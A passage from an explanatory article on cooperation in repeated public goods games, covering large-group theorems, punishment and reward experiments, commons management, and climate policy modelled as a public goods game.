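Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reach a related conclusion using differential privacy, a condition that computer scientists developed to limit what published data reveal about any one person. Two small numbers, ε and γ, measure how much one player's choice can change the probabilities of different signals. On a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1, no player in equilibrium passes up a gain of more than

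δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)

in any round. If a group publishes the share of members who chose each action, with a random error of fixed size, this limit shrinks almost in proportion to 1/N. For a fixed δ, behaviour in a very large group must therefore be close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In the linear game with r fixed, that means almost no contributions.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's result is stronger than earlier arguments of this kind when patience and group size change together. For signals with a fixed number of values, the earlier arguments rule out cooperation only when 1/(1 − δ) is small compared with the square root of N, while the newer result rules it out when 1/(1 − δ) is small compared with N. With a million players, 1/(1 − δ) must be small compared with a thousand rounds for the earlier arguments to apply, and compared with a million rounds for the newer result.

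### Auditing and collective punishment

A group that cannot watch everyone can use random auditing, which makes each player's outcome public with the same small probability in every round. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this is close to the best possible use of limited information. The conditions under which it sustains cooperation differ from those under which cooperation is impossible by a factor of only about log N.

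If the chance of an audit is 10 per cent, the penalty must be at least ten times the gain from free riding to deter it. In a group of 100 with 20 tokens each and r at 1.6, a free rider gains 19.7 tokens. As under grim trigger, a player who is caught can lose at most 12 tokens in each later round, a discounted total of 108 tokens when δ is 0.9. The chance of an audit must then be at least 18 per cent, even if nobody makes mistakes. When δ is 0.99, it can be as low as 1.7 per cent.

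The penalty for failing an audit can be a lower payoff later in the game instead of a fine. Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof divides the game into long blocks of rounds, and the audits in one block determine each player's target payoff in the next. In a public goods game, a player who failed an audit can be asked to contribute more while others contribute less.

A group could instead punish everyone together, by stopping all contributions when too many people fail to give. The best such rule allows a set number of failures, because some are bound to be mistakes. The table shows the least demanding rule for the linear game when r is 1.6 and people make mistakes 1 per cent of the time, assuming the group stops giving for good once failures exceed the limit.

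| Players | Failures overlooked per round | Lowest δ | Average number of rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.52 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.65 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.970 | 33 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.995 | 200 |
| 500 | 13 | 0.99991 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 0.9999997 | 3.4 million |

A group of 1,000 makes ten mistakes per round on average, but the number varies by chance. If the limit is close to ten, cooperation soon ends by accident. If it is far above ten, one free rider almost never changes whether the group exceeds it, so the threat of collective punishment deters nobody unless players value the future enormously. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the patience needed for collective punishment grows almost exponentially with group size, even when the group sees every outcome. With random auditing, their sufficient condition becomes only about 50% more demanding as the group grows from 100 to 1,000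 players, if each player's chance of an audit stays the same.

Sugaya and Wolitzky present this as a formal version of Hume's claim that the threat to abandon the whole project can sustain cooperation between two neighbours but not among a thousand people. Their real-world example is a federation of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec, which monitors individual sales and can fine members or seize their syrup. The example fits the theory but does not test it, and they call for experiments comparing individual with collective punishment in large groups.

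### Bad apples

The auditing result assumes that everyone will contribute if it pays to do so. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) drop this assumption in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*. In their main example, each player has a small, independent chance of being a "bad apple", who never contributes and never gives money to anyone. The rest are rational and can reward contributors by sending them money, but one cent of every dollar sent is lost. They prove that contributions still vanish as the group grows, however patient the players are and however well they observe one another.

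Suppose that 5 of 100 players are bad apples and the other 95 give all their tokens, with r at 1.6. Each bad apple ends with 50.4 tokens and each giver with 30.4. Rewards cannot close this gap, because the givers have to fund them, so their average does not rise. A rational player would therefore do better as a bad apple.

The group could threaten to stop contributing if it finds too many free riders, but it does not know how many bad apples to expect. If each of 10,000 players has a 5 per cent chance of being one, there will be about 500, with a standard deviation of about 22, so one more free rider will not be noticeable. The theorem's limit on cooperation is proportional to the probability of the most likely number of bad apples. That probability is 18 per cent in a group of 100 and 1.8 per cent in a group of 10,000, so the theorem restricts cooperation more in very large groups.

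The penalty from the auditing scheme does not work here either, because it requires a free rider to contribute more later. A bad apple never does this, and a rational free rider can also refuse.

Fines change the outcome because a free rider cannot refuse them. In the example, a fine of more than 20 tokens leaves a free rider with less than a giver has. Rational players then prefer to give, even though the bad apples never will. The next section covers experiments with fines and the question of who will pay to impose them. Rewards can also work if they come from outside the group, such as from a donor who has enough money and is known to be rational.

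In general, cooperation depends on whether the group can push a free rider's payoff below the population average. Suppose people meet in pairs and recognise each other, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Patient players can cooperate because they can refuse to help known free riders. If each act of help also raises the payoff of everyone else in the population by X, and X is above 1, a free rider benefits so much from help between others that cooperation breaks down in a large population. Patient players who observe one another exactly can still sustain cooperation if X is below 1.

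### Reciprocal strategies

Biologists and economists have also studied simple rules that respond only to the previous round. The best known is tit-for-tat, a two-player strategy that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last choice. In a group, the other players may have chosen differently from one another, so there are several ways to extend the strategy.

In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied an extension in which a player gives if at least a certain number of the others gave in the previous round. They found that this kind of reciprocity evolves less easily in larger groups. In the four-player example, if each player gives only when all three others gave, a single mistake ends cooperation within two rounds. If each player gives when at least two others gave, the group recovers at once, but a permanent free rider goes unpunished and earns 44 tokens every round.

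Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2018) suggest proportional tit-for-tat as a more natural extension in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*. A player using it gives with probability equal to the share of the other players who gave in the previous round. Over a long game, this player gives as often as the others do on average and so earns their average payoff, whatever they do.

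Suppose all four players use this strategy and one forgets to give. In the next round, the other three each give with probability 2/3 and the one who forgot gives for certain, so on average three players give again. Without further mistakes, the group has a 75 per cent chance of returning to full contribution and a 25 per cent chance of ending with no contributions. If givers forget 1 per cent of the time and nobody gives by accident, average contributions halve about every 69 rounds.

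Proportional tit-for-tat also gives free riders a weaker reason to change than grim trigger does. If the other three players use it, a selfish player does best by always giving when δ is at least 0.75, whereas under grim trigger 0.5 is enough. In a group of 100 with r at 1.6, δ must be at least 0.994. A player who keeps 20 tokens lowers the others' total by about 20 in the next round but loses only 0.32 tokens as a result, and such losses take many rounds to add up. Mistakes make the effect fade sooner. If givers forget to give 1 per cent of the time, no δ is high enough in groups of more than 61.

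Flávio Pinheiro and colleagues (2014) found in simulations that another simple strategy, "all-or-none", copes well with errors. A player using it gives only if everyone or no one gave in the previous round. After one mistake, nobody gives in the next round, and then everybody gives again. This one-round punishment is too mild to deter free riding in the four-player example, where m is 0.4, but it is enough if m is 0.5 and δ is at least 0.5. In a group of 100 where players make mistakes 1 per cent of the time, all-or-none players keep returning to cooperation but try to give in only 61 per cent of rounds.

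### What one player or an alliance can enforce

Proportional tit-for-tat belongs to a family called zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered for two-player games in 2012. A player who uses one can force a fixed relationship between payoffs over a very long game, whatever the others do:

others' average payoff = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l

The player chooses the slope s and the baseline l within limits set by the game. Hilbe and colleagues extend this to groups and to alliances whose members all use the same strategy, with s then linking the outsiders' average to the allies' average. They describe four main types:

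- **Fair** strategies set s to 1, so both averages are equal.
- **Extortionate** strategies set l to the payoff when nobody gives and s between 0 and 1. The allies then gain more from cooperation than the outsiders.
- **Generous** strategies set l to the payoff from full contribution, again with s between 0 and 1. The allies then bear more of any shortfall.
- **Equalizers** set s to 0, which fixes the outsiders' average payoff at l.

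Suppose 20 players each choose whether to contribute one unit, and r is 4. The table shows how large the allies' average gain can be as a multiple of the outsiders' average gain. Both gains are measured relative to a game in which nobody contributes.

| Allies | Highest ratio of gains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 6 |
| 15 | No limit |

An alliance can reach each of these limits by never contributing. If 15 of the 20 players are allies and all five outsiders contribute, each outsider gets back 4 × 5/20 = 1, which is what they put in, so they gain nothing without the allies' help. Six outsiders would each get back 1.2 and could still profit from cooperating among themselves. In general, extortion has no limit once the alliance's share of the group is at least (r − 1)/r. In the four-player token game, two allies are enough. Fifteen allies out of 20 can also fix the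 outsiders' average payoff at any level between the payoffs for no contribution and full contribution, while 12 can fix it at some of these levels.

Extortion secures a larger share of the gains but can keep the total small. Hilbe and colleagues simulated games with seven players, r = 3 and outsiders who followed random strategies. Extortionate alliances had the largest advantage over outsiders and fair alliances had the least inequality, but generous alliances earned the most if they were large enough. Generosity avoids the harm that allies do to one another when they retaliate against outsiders.

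In the four-player token game, for example, a generous player with s = 0.75 gives with probability 0.77 after giving alongside two of the other three, compared with 0.67 under proportional tit-for-tat. The generous player also gives with probability 0.15 after a round in which nobody gave, so cooperation can restart. However, too much generosity encourages free riding. A generous strategy used by every player is an equilibrium only if s is above (N − 2)/(N − 1), which is 0.67 for four players and 0.95 for twenty.

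The control is weaker in other games. In a volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 20, even a large alliance cannot gain more than 1.25 times as much as the outsiders. *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds* (Frieswijk, Govaert and Cao, 2021) studies games with discounting in which contributions are wasted unless enough players give. Exactly fair strategies do not exist when players discount the future. The threshold rules out equalizers and restricts generosity. With eight players and r = 4, s can be as low as 0.75 if the good needs two contributors, but must be at least 0.93 if it needs seven.

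### Cooperation among strangers

People who keep changing groups may never meet the same free rider again, but they can still punish free riding by defecting against the people they meet next. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that this "contagious" strategy can sustain cooperation among anonymous players who meet in pairs. A player cooperates until a partner defects, and then defects forever with everyone. Defection spreads from pair to pair and eventually reaches the free rider who started it. Kandori also found that cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the population grows, because defection takes longer to get back to the free rider.

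Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, keep the population fixed at 12 and vary the size of the groups that form at random each round. A player earns 1 per round if everyone cooperates and 0 as the only cooperator. Defecting always adds a fixed gain, so each player earns only that gain if nobody cooperates. The table shows which gains are compatible with the contagious strategy when δ is 0.75.

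| Group size | Highest gain from defecting | Lowest gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0 |

If the gain is above the upper limit, a player benefits from starting a wave of defection. If it is below the lower limit, the threat is not credible, because someone who has just met a defector would rather cooperate for a while to slow the wave. The range between the limits is wider in larger groups because defection spreads faster in them, which makes both starting it and trying to contain it less worthwhile. Duffy and Xie find the same pattern in a public goods version of the game when players are patient enough, even though each player's return from a contribution falls as the group grows.

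The contagious strategy is as vulnerable to mistakes as grim trigger. If each of 12 players defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, a wave of defection starts about every nine rounds on average, and nothing in the strategy stops it.

Duffy and Xie tested the effect of group size with students who played for money against computer players. In the main version, each student shared a population of 12 with 11 computers and knew that all of them followed the contagious strategy. This removed any doubt about what the others would do, and any wish to help them. When the gain from defecting was 0.5, the theory allows cooperation in groups of six but not in pairs, and students did cooperate more in groups of six. Cooperation fell significantly when more of the 12 players were human, which Duffy and Xie attribute to strategic uncertainty among the students.

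## Punishment, reward and exclusion

Players who punish a free rider by withholding their own contributions also hurt the contributors in their group, whereas a fine can target one person. Most experiments on fines add a second stage to each round, in which players see what everyone gave and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. In a common version, each token a player spends takes three tokens from the target.

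Withholding a token gains a selfish player 1 − m, so fines deter free riding if

q × f > 1 − m

where q is the chance of a fine and f is its size for each token withheld. In the four-player example, the expected fine must exceed 0.6 per token, or 12 tokens for someone who keeps all 20. If the others always react, they need to spend just over 4 tokens between them. If they react only half the time, the fine must exceed 24 tokens and costs them over 8.

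### The second-order problem

A selfish player will pay to fine a free rider only if the fine will change what the free rider does later. A fine in the last round cannot do this, so if everyone knows which round is last, selfish players won't fine anyone in that round or, by backward induction, in any earlier one. Cooperation without fines fails by the same reasoning.

Even when a fine would change later behaviour, each player would rather have someone else pay to impose it. Suppose a player pays 5 tokens to fine a free rider 15, and the fine makes the free rider contribute all 20 tokens in one later round. Each of the other three players gains 8 tokens from that contribution, so the player who imposed the fine comes out 3 tokens ahead, while the other two come out 8 ahead. Punishment is therefore a public good too. People who contribute but leave the punishing to others are called second-order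 free riders.

In this example the three players face a volunteer's dilemma with c/b = 5/8. In the mixed equilibrium, each imposes the fine with probability 0.21, and the free rider escapes about half the time. The expected fine is 9.4 tokens, which is too low to deter anyone.

The problem shrinks once free riding is rare, because punishers then have few people to fine. If 1 per cent of a large population free rides and each fine costs the punisher 5 tokens, a punisher in a random group of four spends an average of 0.15 tokens per round. Robert Boyd and colleagues argued in 2003 that even weak competition between groups could outweigh such a small cost. This helps explain how punishment survives but not how it starts, because a lone punisher in a group of free riders can't afford to fine them all. After giving 20 tokens, the punisher has 8 left, and fining all three would cost 15.

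Punishers can also coordinate. Suppose each of the three contributors offers to pay 2 tokens towards a fine if the other two do the same. The free rider then loses 18 tokens, and each punisher gains 8 − 2 = 6 if the fine works. Anyone who refuses cancels the fine and gains nothing. In a 2010 model by Boyd and colleagues, people who punish only when enough others signal that they will join can spread even when they start out rare.

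Another solution is to collect the money for punishment before anyone knows whether there will be a free rider. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) analyses a fund that works this way. Suppose each player can pay a fee of 2 tokens, and each fee lets the fund fine every free rider 6 tokens. If three players contribute and pay the fee, the fourth saves 14 tokens by doing neither but loses 18 in fines. The fund can also fine players who contribute but skip the fee, and a fine above 2 tokens is enough to make skipping it unprofitable. However, players pay the fee even when nobody free rides, so full cooperation leaves each with 30 tokens instead of 32. The fund is also hard to start, because a player who contributes and pays the fee when everyone else free rides ends with 6 tokens, while each free rider ends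 with 22.

Reputation may help too, if people prefer to deal with those who have punished free riders. In a repeated game, players can also treat failing to punish as another breach, if they can see who did not punish.

### Experiments with fines

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds of the four-player token game with fines and ten without. Some stayed in the same group, and others changed groups every round. Each punishment point took 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round, and the cost to the punisher rose from 1 token for one point to 30 for ten. In the last round, members of fixed groups gave an average of 18.2 tokens with fines and 3.2 without.

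The further a student's contribution fell below the average, the more heavily the others punished that student. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points. At that rate, a player who kept everything while the other three gave everything would lose about 30 of their 44 tokens.

Fehr and Gächter tested whether students punished others to get larger contributions from the same people later. They used 48 further students who never met anyone twice, and the results were similar to those in the other groups whose members changed. Anger is a more likely motive. In a questionnaire, people imagined meeting someone who gave 2 francs when the rest of the group gave about 16, and rated their anger at 5.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. When the rest gave about 5, the average was 3.8.

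Fines leave a group poorer if they cost more than the higher contributions bring in. In their first round with fines, the Zurich groups earned about 40 per cent less than without them. Fixed groups earned more with fines than without from the fourth round, and groups with changing members only from the ninth.

Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton therefore tested a longer game, putting 207 people into fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds (Yong, 2008, *Why punishment is worth it in the end*). Each token returned 0.5 to every player, so κ was 0.5, as in the four-player example. People in the long game gave more and fined less from the start. Fines paid off in the long game but not in the short one.

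Players in that experiment had only one chance per round to punish, and punishers were anonymous. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports an experiment in which some groups could also retaliate. The 120 participants, students in Melbourne, played the token game for 30 rounds. In the groups that could retaliate, players saw who had punished whom and could keep punishing until nobody wanted to continue. The table compares the effects of fines on contributions and on earnings after all costs.

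| Experiment | Change in contributions | Change in earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of four, changing, 10 rounds | +7.8 tokens | −40% in first round, +10% in last |
| Groups of four, fixed, 10 rounds | +9.5 tokens | −40% in first round, +20% in last |
| Groups of three, 10 rounds | +3.6 tokens | −4.7 tokens |
| Groups of three, 50 rounds | +9.6 tokens | About +3 tokens |
| Groups of four, 30 rounds, no retaliation | +8.4 tokens | 0 in first half, +5.0 tokens in second |
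| Groups of four, 30 rounds, with retaliation | +7.5 tokens | −0.1 tokens in first half, +1.7 in second |

Retaliation barely affected contributions, but some players got into feuds, and spending on fines did not fall over time. The gain of 1.7 tokens is not statistically significant. The difference in earnings between the two kinds of punishment is not significant either, with only ten groups in each condition.

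People may also come to prefer groups with fines. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 students choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a community where members could fine and reward one another and one where they could not. About a third chose the community with sanctions at first, and over 90 per cent did by the end. Contributions in that community rose to nearly the maximum, while in the other they fell to almost nothing.

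### Punishment of contributors

Some people punish those who give as much as they do, or more. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, call this antisocial punishment. They had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the token game in fixed groups for ten rounds, using a design adapted from Fehr and Gächter (2002). Each token a player spent on a fine took three from the target.

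| City | Contribution without fines | Contribution with fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Fines raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. The cities differed only slightly in how harshly students punished free riders, but greatly in how harshly they punished contributors. Cities with more of this antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Low contributors in those cities also responded less to fines, perhaps because giving more would not have protected them from being fined.

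Revenge explains part of this behaviour, since people who had been fined in one round punished contributors more in the next. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where more people excused tax evasion and fare dodging. These are correlations across a few countries, each represented by students, so they do not show what causes the differences. They do cast doubt on the idea that informal punishment can replace courts and police that work badly.

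### When fines raise or lower earnings

These experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which differences matter. In *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) varied 14 features of the game at once, with 7,100 participants. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played for up to 30 rounds, with an m between 0.06 and 0.7. Other features included whether players could chat, see one another's earnings or give rewards. Each setting had two versions that were identical except that players in one could impose fines.

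An earlier version of the paper (Alsobay and colleagues, 2025) explains that the experiment had two waves. The first covered 160 settings, with one group playing each version of a setting. Its results were imprecise because two groups can behave very differently under the same rules. The second covered 20 new, randomly chosen settings, with 8 to 12 repetitions of each version.

To compare games with different returns, the researchers rescaled earnings so that 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything, without fines or rewards. In the token game, 0 corresponds to 20 tokens per player and 1 to 32.

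| Measure | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Earnings, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Earnings, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Largest loss, second wave | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Largest gain, second wave | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Fines raised contributions but lowered average earnings. In the second wave, average earnings fell from 28.6 to 28.2 tokens on the scale of the token game, a drop just short of statistical significance.

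The averages hide large differences between settings. The published summary gives a range from a 44 per cent reduction to a 43 per cent improvement. The 43 per cent comes from the first wave, where the researchers had to pool similar settings to get usable estimates. The largest gain in the more precise second wave was 29 per cent. The second wave's range probably still overstates the true one, because the highest and lowest of 20 estimates are usually partly due to chance. The researchers estimate that real differences between settings account for 37 per cent of the variation in the second wave, and chance for the rest.

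The differences were regular enough to predict. Alsobay and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the first wave. They then used the model to predict each group's earnings with fines in the second wave from the rules and the earnings without fines. The model explained 53 per cent of the variation. The average forecast of 53 academics explained 2 per cent, and that of 500 laypeople explained 5 per cent. None of the 553 forecasters did better than the model.

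Communication was the most useful predictor. When the researchers scrambled the information about which settings had a chat window, the model's error rose by 60 per cent, more than three times the rise for any other feature. Players who can talk can agree on what to expect from one another and whom to fine. But some of this effect may come from chat itself, because chat can raise earnings even without fines. The model takes those earnings into account, but the first wave measured them with only one group per setting.

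Other features helped in some settings and hurt in others. Starting the tokens in the project and letting players withdraw them made fines more effective if players could choose any amount, but less effective if they had to take all or nothing. Longer games made fines more effective only when players could chat. This is hard to reconcile with the gains over time in the 50-round experiment, where players could not chat. Those groups had only three members and played for longer than any in the new study, which may explain the difference.

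The cost and strength of fines hardly affected the model's predictions, although the size of the fine is crucial in the condition for deterrence. This may be because the model predicts earnings rather than contributions. A stronger fine deters more free riding but also destroys more tokens, and the two effects on earnings may roughly cancel. Alsobay and colleagues also consider that the model may have learned accidental patterns about fines in the first wave.

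### Rewards

A reward of 12 tokens for giving everything offers a selfish player the same incentive as a fine of 12 tokens for giving nothing, but the group pays for rewards when people contribute and for fines when they do not. Rewards therefore cost more as cooperation spreads, and fines cost less. Rewards that members fund themselves also fail in large groups with persistent free riders, where fines can succeed. However, a reward can pass tokens from one player to another without loss, whereas a fine that costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3 removes 4 tokens from the group.

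Rewards can help get punishment started. Sasaki and colleagues add a second fund to their model, for rewards. It multiplies voluntary payments and shares them among contributors, with a bonus for those who also pay for fines. The bonus lets punishers spread even when they are very rare at first. Once everyone pays for fines, nobody pays into the reward fund any more. This final state lasts only if the punishment fund also fines people who don't pay into it.

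In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, groups with fines earned more when they could also give rewards. Part of this gain may have been unrelated to contributions. A coin spent on a reward gave the recipient between 0.5 and 1.5 coins, depending on the setting. When it gave more than one coin, two players could both profit by rewarding each other.

### Exclusion and staying out

Suppose three of the four players give everything and exclude the fourth, who gave nothing. The free rider then ends with 20 tokens instead of 44, and would have earned 32 by giving everything. Exclusion need not reduce the others' earnings. If the good is non-rival, they earn 24 tokens each whether or not they share it. If the same total return is split among three people instead of four, they earn 32 each. Fehr and Gächter cite a 1989 model by Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen in which the threat of ostracism keeps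 selfish players cooperating until the last round, even though they know which round is last.

A group that can't keep free riders from using the good can still exclude them from other things. During the British miners' strike of 1984, communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs.

In 2002 Christoph Hauert and colleagues studied a game in which players can contribute, free ride or stay out for a small fixed income. Suppose up to five players take part, and the project triples all contributions and divides them equally among the participants. A player who gives 20 tokens gets back 12 tokens from that contribution in a group of five but 30 in a pair. Anyone who stays out earns 5 tokens.

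The population then cycles. When most people contribute, free riders earn the most and spread. When most people free ride, the project earns nothing and people earn more by staying out. When most people stay out, the few who take part meet in small groups, where contributing is profitable, and contributors spread again. Sasaki and colleagues note that the cycle requires a multiplication factor above 2. With the token game's factor of 1.6, contributing loses money even in a pair, and everyone ends up staying out.

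The cycle keeps contributors from dying out, but it does not make people richer on average. After a full cycle, the share of people who stay out returns to where it began, so the population's average income over the cycle must equal the 5 tokens earned by staying out.

Staying out is more useful when the same people play repeatedly. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, simulated players who remember only the previous round. Players with the most successful strategies responded to a defection with one round of free riding and one of staying out, in either order, and then contributed again. Because the two rounds look different, players can tell which round of the punishment they are in by remembering only the last one. If players do not discount the future, the all-or-none strategy, which punishes for one round, is an equilibrium in groups of four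 only if r is at least 1.6. The two-round punishment can work for any r above 1.33, provided that the payoff for staying out is not too high.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that laboratory experiments on punishment show what people are willing to do, but not how real groups sustain cooperation. Anthropologists have recorded few cases in small societies of individuals making large sacrifices to punish free riders. People gossip, mock offenders, avoid them or act together, which demands little of each person. In the laboratory, *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (Masclet, Noussair and colleagues, 2001) compared fines with a punishment that did not reduce anyone's earnings. Herrmann and colleagues cite it as evidence that disapproval alone can raise low contributions.

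Defenders of the experiments reply that punishment should be rare where the threat of it works. Gächter made this point about the 50-round games, according to Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*. Rarity is therefore weak evidence against punishment and no evidence for it. In 2011, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd offered more direct evidence from the Turkana, East African herders whose communities punish men for cowardice or desertion on cattle raids. But the Turkana decide on these punishments together, which fits Guala's account better than it fits a game in which each player punishes alone. In a field experiment that Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite, fear of retaliation discouraged people from confronting strangers who broke a norm.

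Alsobay and colleagues' results are not a guide to policy either. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Almaatouq, one of the researchers, describes "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings" and recommends running experiments in the relevant setting.

In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed pastures, forests or irrigation canals for generations. Many used graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with repeated or serious offences. Many also gave someone a reason to enforce the rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of the money. Guards in some Japanese villages could demand cash and sake from people they caught breaking the rules of the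 common land.

The fines were often much smaller than the gain from breaking a rule. In Spanish irrigation communities, for example, a farmer could save a crop in a dry season by stealing water and risk only a modest fine. Such a fine would not deter the selfish player of the token game. Ostrom argued that most users are willing to follow the rules as long as others do, which is close to the conditional cooperation that experimenters find in the linear game. In her view, a small fine reminds an offender that people are watching and assures everyone else that they are not being exploited, while a harsh fine for a first mistake could cause resentment. Ostrom also found that failed systems tended to lack several of the features of successful ones. Because those features usually occur together, her cases cannot show how much the sanctions contributed on their own.

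## Climate change as a public goods game

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from. A country that cuts its emissions pays for the cut, but every country shares the benefit. In this public goods game, countries are the players and emission cuts are their contributions.

The counterpart of m is what a country gets back from a dollar it spends on cuts. Suppose the dollar prevents damage worth r dollars worldwide, and a share s of that damage would have fallen on the country itself. Then

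m = r × s

If four countries suffer equal shares of the damage and r is 1.6, each has an m of 0.4, as in the token game. With the same r, a country that suffers 1 per cent of the damage has an m of only 0.016.

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage from one more tonne of emissions, and the national social cost of carbon is the part that falls on one country. A selfish government would make only the cuts that cost less per tonne than its national figure, while the best policy for the world includes every cut that costs less than the global figure. Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency switched from the global figure to the national one during President Trump's first term. Counting only damage within the United States, together with using higher discount rates, lowered the official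 estimate from $43 a tonne to between $3 and $5.

### National shares of the benefit

Agarwala and Tol estimate the national cost for nearly every country by combining published estimates of total climate damage with a simple model of the economy and the climate. Hwang and Tol (2025), in *National social cost of carbon*, instead add up separate effects, such as those on farming, heating, health and coastlines, in 198 countries. The table gives each country's share of the global total. A negative share means that the country would gain from further emissions. The range in the third column comes from different assumptions about how vulnerability depends on income. The percentages in the last two headings are the yearly rates at which the model discounts future welfare.

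| Country | Agarwala and Tol, main estimate | Agarwala and Tol, range | Hwang and Tol, 3% | Hwang and Tol, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19% | 1 to 33% | 15% | 11% |
| China | 12% | 4 to 17% | 46% | 29% |
| India | 6% | 1 to 23% | −7% | −2% |
| Germany | 4% | 0.4 to 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Russia | 2% | 1 to 2% | 21% | 11% |
| Bangladesh | 0.5% | 0.04 to 4% | −0.4% | −0.1% |
| Fiji | 0.01% | 0.003 to 0.01% | Near 0 | 0.01% |

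Estimates for large countries vary widely. Agarwala and Tol's main estimate assumes that a country twice as rich as another loses about 22 per cent less relative to its income. If income has no effect on relative losses, the US share rises to 27 per cent. If the effect is four times as strong as in the main estimate, the US share falls to 1 per cent and India's rises to 23 per cent. Hwang and Tol get a negative figure for India because carbon dioxide helps crops grow, and a large one for Russia because they expect its water resources to dry up.

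An earlier study by Ken Caldeira and colleagues found nearly the opposite. According to Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Will Cost U.S. More in Economic Damage*, it found that India's share of the damage was four times its share of emissions, and that Russia could gain from warming in the short term. Agarwala and Tol object that the damage model used in this study overstates losses in hot countries and understates them in cold ones.

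There is less doubt about small countries. In Agarwala and Tol's main estimate, only 17 countries bear more than 1 per cent of worldwide damage. For the United States to break even on its own emissions cut, each dollar spent would have to prevent about $5 of damage worldwide. For Fiji, the figure is about $11,000. The 27 members of the European Union together account for 18 per cent of the damage, so if they decided as one player, their incentive to cut emissions would be almost as strong as that of the United States.

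The value of r is uncertain too. Agarwala and Tol's main estimate of the global cost is about $1.80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which they describe as low for the literature. Hwang and Tol's estimate is $8.40 at the 3 per cent rate. When they replace their separate effects with a single damage curve, the result ranges from $1.10 to $189 depending on the curve.

Whether a country gains from a joint plan also depends on its share of the total cost, c. It gains only if r × s is greater than c. In the study by Caldeira and colleagues, China's share of emissions was four times its share of the damage. If countries divided the cost in proportion to emissions, China would gain only if each dollar prevented more than $4 of damage, while India would gain at anything above 25 cents. Agarwala and Tol similarly compare the harm each country's emissions do to others with the harm it suffers from theirs.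 China does $8.1 billion a year more harm than it suffers, and Japan suffers $1.7 billion more than it does.

### Side benefits and cheaper technology

Burning less coal also gives a country cleaner air, which it does not have to share with the rest of the world. If each dollar spent on cuts brings v dollars of such private benefits, a selfish country makes the cut when

m + v ≥ 1

With an r of 1.6 and a share of 19 per cent, the United States has an m of about 0.31, so it would need private benefits of 69 cents per dollar, while Fiji would need almost the full dollar.

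Falling technology costs have a similar effect. If m is 0.31 and v is 0.2, a dollar returns 51 cents, so the country does not act. If the cost of the cut halves, a dollar buys twice as much and returns $1.02. Once clean power is cheaper than coal, a country gains by switching even if it cares nothing about the climate, so that part of its emissions no longer poses a dilemma. The dilemma remains for cuts that are still expensive. It also applies to developing the technology, if other countries can copy it without sharing the cost.

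### Dutta and Radner's model

The token game starts afresh in every round, but greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere, so this year's emissions do damage for decades. Dutta and Radner (2009), in *A strategic analysis of global warming*, include this build-up in a repeated game between countries. Emissions bring a country economic benefits at a diminishing rate and add to a world stock of gases. A fraction λ of the stock remains from one period to the next, and each tonne in it costs country i an amount cᵢ per period. A tonne emitted now therefore does damage to country i with a present value of

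dᵢ = δcᵢ + δ²λcᵢ + δ³λ²cᵢ + … = δcᵢ / (1 − δλ)

If δ is 0.97 and 99 per cent of the stock remains each year, dᵢ is about 24 times the damage in a single year. Because damage is proportional to the stock, an extra tonne does the same harm however much gas is already in the air. Countries therefore face the same choice in every period, and the theory of repeated games applies.

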